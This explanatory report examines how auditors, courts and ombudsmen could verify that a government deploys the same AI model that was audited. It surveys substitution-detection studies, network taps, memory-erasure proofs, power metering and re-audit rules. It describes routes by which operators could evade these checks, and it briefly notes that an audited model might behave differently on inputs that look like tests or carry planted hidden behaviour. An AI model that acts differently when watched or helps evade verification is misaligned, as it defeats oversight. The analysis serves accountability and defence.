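For each model, the auditor secretly selects about 30% of the vocabulary and trains an adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts them in a published summary:

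Z = (number of selected tokens − expected number) / standard deviation.

Suppose genuine summaries of a given length contain 50 selected tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 31 has a Z of −3.8 and probably came from another model. In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, SumMark's average detection rate for substitutions ranged from 97.5% to 100%, depending on the subject, with 1% false alarms. For the hardest pair of models, it detected 87.4%.

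Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced the average to 79% in the mathematics tests. When an attacker trained a substitute model on genuine summaries, it passed the test up to 63% of the time. More seriously for the ministry, the mark authenticates only the summary, so an official could have the audited model write the summary and a different model write the decision. The manifest also has to include the adapter.

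### How often resellers supply something else

Resellers are easier to test than the ministry because the developer's own service can provide the reference answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, and tested three popular ones on eight models each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

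A fingerprinting program sent fixed questions to the resellers' models and looked for the closest match among known models. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 (46%) matched a model other than the advertised one, and three more matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. The models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download.

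Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also checked the program on services they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm, so chance doesn't explain the 11 it flagged. But in two of the 11 cases, the program matched the service to a larger model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini. A reseller trying to save money has no obvious reason to supply a larger model, so the program may have confused the two.

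A correct match didn't guarantee quality either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, yet they got about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The study can't establish the cause. The 46% figure also doesn't describe the whole market, because the researchers tested only three of the 17 resellers, chosen partly for their popularity.

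In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of the services differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as a different model would. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though the team says it didn't share the work with any of the companies before publication. More recently, Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that host the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in software, so the result is better evidence of how much hosting varies than of fraud.

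### Passing the test while cheating, and failing it while honest

A cheating service has to recognize test questions before it can route them to the genuine model. The ministry could easily spot IRIS's requests for random digits, because citizens seldom ask a benefits office for those. The MMD test can use ordinary questions but has to repeat each one, which also looks suspicious. API-TAIL needs only one answer to each question. A journalist could collect these answers from many real citizens over several weeks, with their permission, and the ministry would have no obvious way to pick out the test questions.

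But API-TAIL requires the weights, and the ministry's model is closed. If the developer also sells the model to the public, that service might provide reference answers, though the tester would have to reproduce the ministry's system prompt and settings. Otherwise, the best reference is a set of answers recorded during the audit. The auditor could ask 25 ordinary questions ten times each and keep the questions and answers secret. A year later, a court could ask the ministry's service the same questions and compare the old and new answers with the MMD test. The auditor should prepare several sets of questions, since the ministry can save any it receives.

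Honest services can fail the test because of their settings. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the settings they treated as legitimate, the test flagged the service run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of short-answer audits. Repeating the test removes false alarms caused by chance, but a service with unusual settings will keep failing.

### What a result is worth

Suppose a consumer group checks 1,000 services, of which 100 cheat, using a test that catches 70% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest services. It will flag 70 cheats and 45 honest services, so about four in ten of its accusations will be wrong. Before naming anyone, it should therefore retest the flagged services with new questions and ask their operators about their settings.

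These tests cost little and are most useful to a customer who suspects a company of saving money. They're a poor way to look for a few altered decisions. A journalist who suspects the ministry of treating one district unfairly would do better to compare its answers to claims that are identical except for the district. A consistent difference would be newsworthy whichever model produced it.

A failed test is evidence that the service's answers differed from the reference on those questions and dates. It can't show why they differed or whether anyone meant to deceive. A pass is weaker evidence, because the tester may have asked too few questions or the service may have recognized them as a test. A journalist can publish a failed test with the questions, the number of answers and the false alarm rate, and ask the ministry to explain it. A court can order the ministry to disclose its settings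 and have an expert repeat the comparison using those settings. If the difference remains, the court has good grounds to demand the logged answers and a reference run.

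## How an unaudited model could still be used when every check passes

Suppose the court gets the logged answers, orders the reference run, and finds that everything matches. Suppose also that the manifest is in the log and the servers' attestation reports are valid. An unaudited model could still have drafted some of the ministry's decisions, because each check depends on assumptions that it doesn't test.

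### Letters that never reach the verified servers

The ombudsman's gateway works only if every claim passes through it. But some claims arrive on paper or by telephone, and the official who types them in could use a different model, leaving the verifier with nothing to rerun.

Comparing the number of decisions with the number of logged drafts can reveal the gap. If the ministry issued 30,000 decisions in a month and the gateway logged only 28,500 drafts, the ombudsman can ask where the other 1,500 came from. Officials will have written some of them unaided, so the ministry has to record those separately.

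To close the gap, the law could require every decision to carry either a receipt number from the gateway or the name of the official who wrote it without AI. Citizens could look up the number, and a court could set aside a decision that had neither. An official could still falsely claim to have written a decision without AI, but would have to sign their name to that claim.

### Components missing from the manifest

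Every comparison with the manifest depends on the manifest being complete. Suppose a program on the ministry's web server rewrites the model's answers before citizens see them, and the auditor didn't know about it. The servers that run the model will still pass attestation because the program runs elsewhere. A reference run will also pass if the verifier compares its result with the model's answer before the program rewrites it.

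The verifier should compare the rerun's result with the letter the citizen actually received, which would expose the rewriting. Starting the rerun from the letter the citizen sent also exposes text that someone added to the request.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft about treaties between rival states, applies this idea to all data leaving a group of servers. All or nearly all of that data should follow from the incoming data and the declared software. The auditor then doesn't have to think of every possible component, because an undeclared one produces outgoing data that the ministry can't explain. Cankaya isn't sure how practical this is, since the same cables also carry logins, file transfers and other routine traffic.

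### An approved list that is too wide or too old

A gateway that accepts any version on an approved list works only if all of them are good enough for every letter. After three years the list might contain twelve versions. The gateway would accept any of them, even if the auditor had since discovered a flaw in one and another was approved only for internal drafting, without the misuse filter.

Even if two audited versions are both sound, one may be slightly stricter about benefit claims. The ministry could use that version for a single district, and every answer would still come from an audited model. The receipts identify the version, so a verifier who counts them by date and district would see that one district was treated differently.

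The log should therefore give each version an expiry date and a permitted use, and the gateway should reject any version that has expired or is being used for something else. If two versions are in service at once, the gateway should choose between them at random. Cankaya points out that a computer can check whether a model is on a list, but deciding whether it belongs there takes judgment, so somebody has to keep reviewing the list.

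### The right version behaving differently

An audit also relies on its questions resembling the inputs the model will receive in use. The audited model may respond differently to inputs that look like tests, or react to a phrase the auditor never tried. Confirming that the deployed model is the audited one won't reveal such behavior, so someone has to keep examining the model's answers. Cankaya suggests keeping the committed records so that inspectors can screen them again with newer software. Anyone who had planted a hidden behavior would then have to anticipate what future software could find, though Cankaya lists detecting such behavior as an open problem.

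### A second model that nobody reported

The minister needs an unrestricted model for only a few tasks and has a strong reason to keep the public service flawless. Two 80 GB GPUs could run a model of about 100 GB, which is the size of the ministry's model when quantized to 4 bits.

The checks on the public service assume that the verified machines do nothing else and that there are no other machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats accounting for all the work done in known data centers and finding hidden ones as separate problems. It covers treaties on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and deliberately excludes smaller activities. The minister's two GPUs would be far too small for such a treaty, which limits how much the ministry's verifier can borrow from the paper's proposals.

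The basic method for known machines is compute accounting. The verifier adds up the declared work it has confirmed and compares the total with what the machines could have done. If the ministry's servers could give two million answers a day and gave one million, half their capacity is unexplained. Even a full account can be misleading, because chips often repeat operations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a training run that an operator declares as 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

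### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A hidden model is useful only if its answers get out. Cankaya would therefore put network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, on every cable between a group of servers and the outside world:

1. A passive splitter copies the light in the optical fiber. It consists of fused glass without any electronics, so both sides can inspect it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting it, and sends the hashes to the verifier and the ministry.
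3. The ministry recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else, and keeps the traffic itself.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The ministry has to enter the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers in its own building.
5. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the declared work and compare the results.

The ministry, the verifier and a third party would each supply one of the isolated computers, and a result would be released only if all of them agreed. Missing records would count as a failed check, as they do in a reference run.

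*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device for this purpose. The device also removes messages that an operator could hide in packet timing or address labels. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Data can also leave by radio, sound or the power lines, so Cankaya wants sensors for suspicious emissions and a continuous watch on who enters the building and what they touch. The draft aims to keep hidden transmissions below kilobits per second, which is much easier than stopping them completely. That limit might be enough to protect a treaty on huge projects. But a 300-token answer is about 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits, so one kilobit per second would let out about 9,000 answers a day, when the minister may need only a few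 hundred.

### Checking what the memory contains

Another approach is to leave no room in the server's memory for a second model. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a server for randomly chosen pieces of the data it is supposed to hold and times the reply. According to Cankaya, reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The reply time should therefore reveal whether the data is in the server's own memory, though Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending challenges at random times, in a form that a GPU can answer while continuing its normal work.

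For the ministry, correct replies about the audited weights wouldn't be enough to rule out the use of an unaudited model. On a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, the audited weights take up 400 GB of memory and leave 240 GB free. Citizens' requests need part of that, but an unaudited 100 GB model could still fit when the service is quiet.

The verifier can deal with the remaining space by demanding a proof of memory erasure. The ministry stops the service and fills all the memory with numbers the verifier can predict, then answers questions about random positions. If the numbers occupy all the space, nothing else can be stored there. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, describes tests of this on servers with NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

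The server computes the numbers itself, because sending enough random data over the network would take too long. Each number, or label, depends on earlier ones:

label(n) = hash(n, labels of several earlier positions).

A cheating server might store only some of the labels and recompute the others when the verifier asks for them. To prevent this, the verifier allows very little time for each reply. In samdorey's test, recomputing a missing label took at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor could compute only about 40,900 in the assumed limit of one millisecond. The server could therefore answer in time only if it had stored the label.

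The ministry has to wipe all its connected machines at once, or it could move the second model from one to another. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) notes that until 2019, every software method of this kind assumed that the device got no outside help. Scaling up from the tests, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks. With 15 TB of disks, it could take over 24 hours. If the ministry's servers had no disks and also took 43 minutes, then at the average rate about 30,000 letters would have to wait, and fewer at night.

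An erasure proof doesn't show what the ministry loads afterwards, so it works best together with network taps. After a wipe, a second model would have to come in from outside. A 100 GB model would stand out on a tapped cable, because a day's letters and answers come to only about 4 GB of plain text. Smuggling the model in at one kilobit per second would take 25 years.

A new system prompt, however, takes only seconds to smuggle in. The minister might be able to run the audited weights with different instructions, without needing a second set of weights. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of approved models for forbidden purposes.

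### Measuring power

A verifier can put a meter on the power supply without trusting any software on the machine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could go undetected with such a meter. The main difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, declared work in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending largely on the numbers involved. The hidden work that needed the least energy used 0.51 picojoules per operation. An operator could therefore do the declared work with little energy, claim that it needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

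In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. The hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a multiple of that capacity, is then

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16.

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the GPU draws when idle. The result can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the GPU processes twice as fast. The result is an upper limit that assumes the best case for the operator, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. With the most additional checks, including reruns of the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. Servers that could give a million answers a day could then still give up to about 59,000 hidden ones.

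The pattern of the current reveals more than the total energy does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program trained on the current from declared work (reading prompts, generating text and standing idle) raised an alarm when the current looked different. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but less than half an hour of that was inference, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server is uncertain.

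The method can also fail without any sign of trouble. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings the program learned from, but used it to set the alarm threshold, the program missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. An operator could cause a similar failure by running hidden work while the verifier makes the recordings. Verifiers therefore need to witness the recordings and then test the program with work it should flag.

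The experiment used a tiny model of 168 million weights, and the hidden work was training. The minister would instead be hiding one model's inference behind another's, and the patterns of those two workloads would probably look much more alike.

### Machines that the verifier doesn't know about

None of these devices helps if the second model runs on a server in another building or one that an official rents abroad. The verifier can compare purchase records with an inventory and search for missing machines, but two GPUs are easy to buy through someone else.

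People may be the best source of evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs and interviews with staff, which need little new technology and could start soon. They expect operators will be able to get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. But the minister may need only one technician and one trusted aide, and Baker and colleagues say the success of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

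### Adversaries who must stay hidden

Most of these methods are meant to make cheating risky, since they can't make it impossible. Cankaya relies on the idea of a covert adversary, who will cheat only if nobody finds out. Such an adversary is deterred if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If exposure would harm the minister ten times as much as cheating would help, a detection chance of just over 10% is enough to deter cheating. The verifier can add several imperfect checks, and the minister has to get past all of them every time. But the minister can rehearse in secret on a copy of the system, so the first real attempt may be well executed.

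Deterrence weakens if the minister can blame every failed check on a fault. A hash can fail to match because of a software error or a damaged memory chip, so a verifier who calls every mismatch fraud will soon lose credibility. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of error or malice. The ministry might first have to release the records for the failed check, then allow a second rerun, and finally hand over the machine.

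Better detection won't deter an adversary who doesn't care about being seen. A minister who controls parliament and the courts, for example, would face almost no consequences if caught using an unaudited model.

### A verifier who is captured, ignored or dismissed

Every method depends on an honest person looking at the results and somebody acting on them. The minister could appoint a friend as ombudsman, ignore a failed check, or abolish the office. An ombudsman loyal to the minister might check fewer answers or accept every excuse.

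If the law requires the ombudsman to publish the number of checks, failures and unanswered requests on fixed dates, outsiders can see when the numbers shrink or the reports stop. Several verifiers, each appointed by a different body and free to publish alone, would be harder to capture than one. The rules can also count a refused inspection as a violation, a practice in nuclear non-proliferation that Baker and colleagues mention.

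The verifier shouldn't have too much power either. If the ombudsman could shut down the benefits service on their own, that power would give others a reason to capture the office. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. These arrangements make it harder to hide a captured verifier, but they can't force a government to obey an honest one.

### Which method would notice which route

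In this table, "no" means the check would pass even if the ministry were using the route. The entries for a captured verifier show whether someone else could still do the check.

| Route | Log | Attestation | Rerun | Proof | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters diverted | No | If the sender requires it | If an outsider logged the letter | If the citizen requires one | If it affects many answers |
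| Component missing from the manifest | No | If it is in the measured software | If it changed a sampled answer | If it changed a proved answer | If it affects many answers |
| Approved list too wide or old | If someone checks dates and uses | No | No | No | If the tester compares with the current version |
| Second deployment | No | No | No | No | No |
| Verifier captured | Others can read it | Others can check reports | Only with the weights | Others can check proofs | Others can run it |
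| Audited model behaves differently | No | No | No | No | No |

If the ministry pays a company to run its model, the ombudsman should concentrate on the first three rows, because a secret second model would only add to the company's costs. Receipts, dated approvals and reruns that start from the citizen's own copy of the letter would guard against most of what the company might try, and they also help against a rogue engineer.

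Spending more on reruns of the public service wouldn't help against the minister, because reruns can't detect a second deployment. The ombudsman would do better to watch what a second model needs, especially citizens' data. No model can sort citizens by their political views without information about them, and the ministry's archive of letters is the obvious source. If the archive keeps an access log that the ministry can't edit, a log entry showing an unexplained copy of two million letters would justify an inspection, even if nobody had found a second server.

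## Handling updates: which changes need a new audit

Most of the methods so far treat a changed hash as a warning, but hashes change all the time at a well-run ministry. Engineers patch the operating system, and when benefit rates go up in January, somebody has to correct the prompt. Each change produces a manifest that no auditor has examined.

Suppose a full audit takes six weeks and the ministry makes 30 changes a year. Auditing one year's changes would take 180 weeks, or about three and a half years, and known security holes would stay open in the meantime. If the ministry may approve its own changes instead, it can turn the audited model into a different one within months, in steps that each look harmless, and still advertise the audit. The ministry needs a re-audit trigger, which is a rule set in advance for which changes to a deployed system require a new audit. Regulators in other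 fields have been writing such rules for years.

### Notice instead of permission

FedRAMP is the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. It used to make providers ask for permission before a significant change. As FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains, this gave companies a strong reason to build separate government versions of their services. In February 2026 it opened an alternative to all providers, in which they only have to notify their government customers. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules:

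| Type of change | Example | What the provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches | No notice |
| Adaptive | Another model in an approved AI service, if no new service sees federal data | Notice within 10 business days afterwards |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that affects federal data in a different way | Notice 30 and 10 business days before, and more notices afterwards |
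| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to another class | A new assessment |

Providers have been able to use these rules since July 4, 2026. The rules become binding on January 1, 2027 for services that are already certified, except those on the older of the two certification tracks, which have until June 1.

FedRAMP's trigger is a risk to security. Its page on the older process, *Significant Changes*, uses a definition from the US standards agency NIST, which describes a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". A new model can reject far more benefit claims than the old one while keeping the data just as safe. Under these rules that could be an adaptive change, and the agency might hear about it two weeks after it happened. The provider decides the type of each change and has to keep a record of that decision.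 FedRAMP can ask to see the record but normally can't insist on approving a change first.

### Approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has a rule that suits the ministry better. A manufacturer must generally apply again if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. That would be a heavy burden for AI software that improves with retraining, so the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents:

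- a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the method for developing and testing each one, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another application. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of changes, each specific enough to test, and the changes have to stay within the device's intended use. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients may qualify. The manufacturer also has to state in the plan whether an update will be the same everywhere or differ between clinics. An auditor should ask a ministry with many districts the same question.

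If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized. Changing the plan usually requires a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but the power to approve such plans comes from a statute. The FDA (2025) lists an August 2025 edition of the guidance as final and describes the plan's contents in the same way.

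To handle the yearly change in benefit rates, the ministry and the auditor could agree during the first audit that the ministry may replace the figures in one paragraph of the system prompt. With the new figures, the model must calculate 500 test claims correctly and still refuse to sort citizens by their political views. Every January, the ministry would run these tests, send the results to the auditor and enter the new manifest in the log. An update that changes any other wording in the prompt falls outside the agreed plan and needs the auditor's approval.

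### "Substantial modification" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits count as high-risk, so a European version of the ministry would fall under this rule. The rule doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

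The European Commission (2025) published separate guidelines for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* gives the threshold as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk (the most capable class) and a third of 10^23 for the rest.

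A fine-tune that removes the ministry's audited refusal would come nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each would need

6 × 200 billion × 10 million = 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

That is about 2,800 times less than the lower of the two substitute thresholds. If the original developer does the fine-tuning, no amount of compute makes the result a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A compute threshold is a reasonable way to settle who has to write a model's documentation, as the guideline does, but it would be a very poor trigger for a new audit.

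### Repeated audits and altered weights in recent law

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The requirement, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), applies from January 1, 2028 to developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the law, which includes publishing and following its own safety framework. A company could pass without the auditor identifying a particular version of a model.

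The developer must publish a new report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a model meets that description. Unauthorized modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer then has 72 hours to report it. The Act does not require proof that a deployed model is the one an auditor or evaluator examined. The Act covers only people and nongovernmental organizations, so it would not apply to the ministry.

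Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's earlier SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Cooley points out that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, so a model deployed in those states may have no audited version to compare it with.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so it can't require anyone to prove which model is running.

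Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments published in June, would go further than Illinois on altered weights. Any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights would be a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the developer would have 15 days to report it. The rule would cover the rogue engineer who replaces the ministry's weights, but not an edited system prompt, which xAI blamed for Grok's remarks about South Africa. It also might not cover a change ordered by the minister, because an operator can argue that the change was authorized.

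Anthropic also proposes a behavioral trigger. A developer would have to publish new test results when it releases a model for general use that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in certain areas of catastrophic risk, or that has materially weaker safeguards. This is closer than a count of operations to what the ministry's auditor wants to know. The proposal would not require developers to prove that evaluators and customers get the same model.

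### Names that point to the newest version

A trigger for a new audit works only if the ministry knows about the change. Many suppliers offer a model or software under two kinds of name. One refers to a fixed version and often includes a date or number. The other, often ending in "latest", refers to the supplier's most recent release. An engineer who puts the second kind in the ministry's settings file approves every future update without seeing it. The file's hash stays the same when the software it fetches changes, so checking that hash won't reveal the update.

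The manifest should identify each component by its hash, and the machines should block any attempt to fetch a component by name alone. Even a model name that includes a date isn't enough if someone else runs the model, because the system behind the name can still change.

Keeping the model at one version also stops automatic repairs, so someone at the ministry has to read the supplier's security notices. That version may not remain available for long, since Facchini found that providers sometimes retire a model within a year. If the ministry rents its model, the contract should require enough notice of retirement to complete an audit of the successor. Six months would comfortably cover a six-week audit and the time to repair any problems found.

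### Which change needs what

The ministry could use the following triggers. In every row, the ministry signs the request, and the new manifest goes into the transparency log before the gateway accepts it.

| Change | Evidence for the auditor | Other signatures | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Hash, source code and a matching independent build | Auditor's automatic check | Rerun 1,000 recorded letters with the same seeds |
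| New system prompt | Full text with the changes marked | Auditor | Refusals, equal treatment and every topic the new text touches |
| New tool | Code and a list of what it can read or alter | Auditor, owner of the database | How the model uses the new access, including when a letter contains hidden instructions |
| Requantization | Hash of the original weights, the full recipe and a matching rebuild | Auditor, whoever quantized the model | All the audit's automated tests, on the old and new versions |
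| Fine-tune | Starting hash, training examples, settings and a record of the training | Developer, auditor | Full audit |
| New model | Complete new manifest | Developer, auditor | Full audit |

The patch is the only change in the table that a machine can approve. If all 1,000 answers are identical, the auditor can be 95% confident that the patch alters fewer than 0.3% of answers to letters of that kind. That still allows up to 3,000 altered answers a day, and the test could easily miss a change that affects only one rare phrase, so the auditor also needs the source code and the matching build. A patch to the inference software may change the rounding, in which case some answers will differ even if nobody has tampered with the model. A person should then review the differences before signing.

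Even a short new prompt needs a person's signature, because an automatic rule based on the number of changed words would let a single harmful sentence through.

Requantization calls for automated tests but not automatically a full new audit, because the weights come from an audited model by a known recipe. The tests should cover refusals as well as general knowledge, since a model can stop refusing some requests without scoring lower on knowledge tests. If the requantized version does worse on any finding that mattered in the audit, the auditor should treat it as a new model.

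Small changes also add up. Suppose the rules allow a new prompt to raise the share of rejected claims by at most half a percentage point. If the auditor compared each prompt only with its predecessor, ten prompts that each raised the share by 0.4 points would all pass, and together they would raise it by four points. Comparing each version with the last fully audited version would stop the second prompt, at 0.8 points. A full audit every year, regardless of what has changed, would catch slower drift that the tests don't measure.

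The ministry shouldn't decide which row a change belongs in, because it has a strong incentive to call a new tool a patch. The auditor can automatically compare the hashes in the old and new manifests to see which components have changed, then assign the change to the strictest row that applies.

### When a repair can't wait

The ministry has to fix some flaws the same day, such as a hole in the inference software that criminals are using to read citizens' letters. FedRAMP lets providers make any significant change in an emergency and supply the notices and assessment afterwards, but it sets no deadline for the assessment. If the operator is suspect, that omission would defeat the whole system, because the ministry could declare an emergency and never have the change audited.

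An emergency path for the ministry might have these steps:

1. Two named officials sign the new manifest and a short statement of the danger.
2. The log records the version as an emergency release that expires after 72 hours.
3. The gateway accepts it and logs every answer as usual, so that the verifier can later rerun any of them.
4. The auditor carries out the tests in the table and either signs the version or rejects it.
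5. If the auditor hasn't signed by the deadline, the gateway stops accepting the version without waiting for anyone's decision.

The ministry gives three million answers in 72 hours, so the emergency path has to be narrow. It could cover patches, switching off a tool and making a filter stricter. New weights would never qualify, and a fault that seems to require a new prompt can usually wait if officials take over the affected letters. The rules should also limit the number of emergencies, say to two in three months, because otherwise the ministry could start a new one every 72 hours. A system that gets its updates on disks carried into a sealed building would need a longer deadline, and an online gateway could hardly enforce it.

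The auditor could abuse the deadline as well, or be on holiday. If a second auditor also had the right to sign, one absence would not shut down the benefits service.

### Going back to an earlier version

If an update fails, returning to the last audited version is usually the quickest fix. The ministry should keep that version's files on its own disks, since the supplier may have deleted them, and should practice the switch in advance. The gateway must still accept the old version, so the log should mark it as an approved fallback until a fixed date.

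The old version still has the flaw that the update repaired, and the ministry's staff could deliberately cause a failure to return to it. The gateway should therefore refuse revoked versions as fallbacks too. When no safe version remains, officials have to write the letters themselves until there is one.

When the ministry rolls back an update, it also has to restore every component in an earlier manifest. If it restores only the old prompt and keeps the new software and tools, it creates a combination that the auditor may never have tested. Five components with two versions each can make 32 combinations, and the audit covered perhaps two of them.

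### Checking that a fine-tune followed the agreed procedure

In the table, a fine-tune requires a record of the training, because the auditor could read all 20,000 approved examples and still not know whether the ministry trained on only those or added a few hundred of its own. If the auditor has the weights and enough GPUs, it can check by repeating the fine-tuning itself. If the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, the auditor needs evidence from those machines.

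The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, called AFTUNE, applies its spot checks to training as well as to answers. Training proceeds in steps. In each one the model processes some examples, and the software calculates gradients, numbers that indicate how to adjust the weights. AFTUNE divides the whole run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few steps:

1. The company publishes the hash of the starting model, and the client specifies the examples and the training settings.
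2. During training, the software saves the activations and gradients that cross the edges between groups of layers. It also saves the weights and the optimizer's internal state (the running averages it uses to size each adjustment) at intervals.
3. The company sends the client the hashes of everything it has saved.
4. When the training is over, the client picks some blocks at random.
5. A TEE loads each chosen block, compares the saved numbers with the hashes, repeats the calculation and checks that the results agree within a small tolerance.

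Each block's output is the next block's input, so the blocks form a chain from the audited weights to the new ones. In the tests, fine-tuning took 11% to 28% longer for a model with 14 billion weights and 18% to 36% longer for one with 8 billion. The larger model's records took up 179 to 304 GB for 2,048 examples, depending on block size, so 20,000 examples would produce about 1.7 to 3 TB. A model the size of the ministry's would presumably need far more storage. Checking one block of the 14-billion-weight model took between half a minute and two minutes.

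If the company falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, a random check of ten would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. A company trying to avoid detection would falsify as few blocks as possible, and if it falsified only one, the chance would fall to 1%. The client can do better by checking the blocks where a particular kind of cheating has to appear. Any secret training examples have to pass through the first layers, so the client can check the first block of layers at every training step. The client should wait until the company has sent all its hashes, because earlier checks might reveal a pattern that the company could avoid.

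The tolerance leaves some room for manipulation. Rounding errors stayed small when the TEE repeated the training in a common 16-bit format, but they were large enough for an attacker to exploit when it repeated the model's answers in that format. A 32-bit format reduced these errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. AFTUNE also assumes that nobody has broken the TEE, so the ministry shouldn't house it.

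A fine-tune can follow the agreed procedure exactly and still damage the model. Fine-tuning on twenty thousand polite and accurate letters about housing benefit might weaken the model's refusal to sort citizens by their political views, even though none of the letters mentions politics. The auditor therefore still has to test the finished model, and the new hash goes on the approved list only if the model still refuses such requests.

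## Checking models on classified and disconnected networks

Suppose the ministry also runs a copy of its model for its fraud investigators, on a classified network with no outside connection. The verifier can't download chip certificates from AMD or firmware hashes from NVIDIA. Citizens can't read the log, journalists can't send test questions, and the developer can't see the system. The ministry's administrators control every machine, including the one that would verify the model.

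The US military offers the best view of AI models on classified networks, partly because a dispute with one supplier ended up in court.

### Which models run there

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts its cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified data, level 6 for classified, and level 7 for top secret, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). In May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to bring AI to levels 6 and 7. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists these companies but no model versions. DefenseScoop couldn't find out which of the eight already had full authorization, and the department didn't answer its request for more information.

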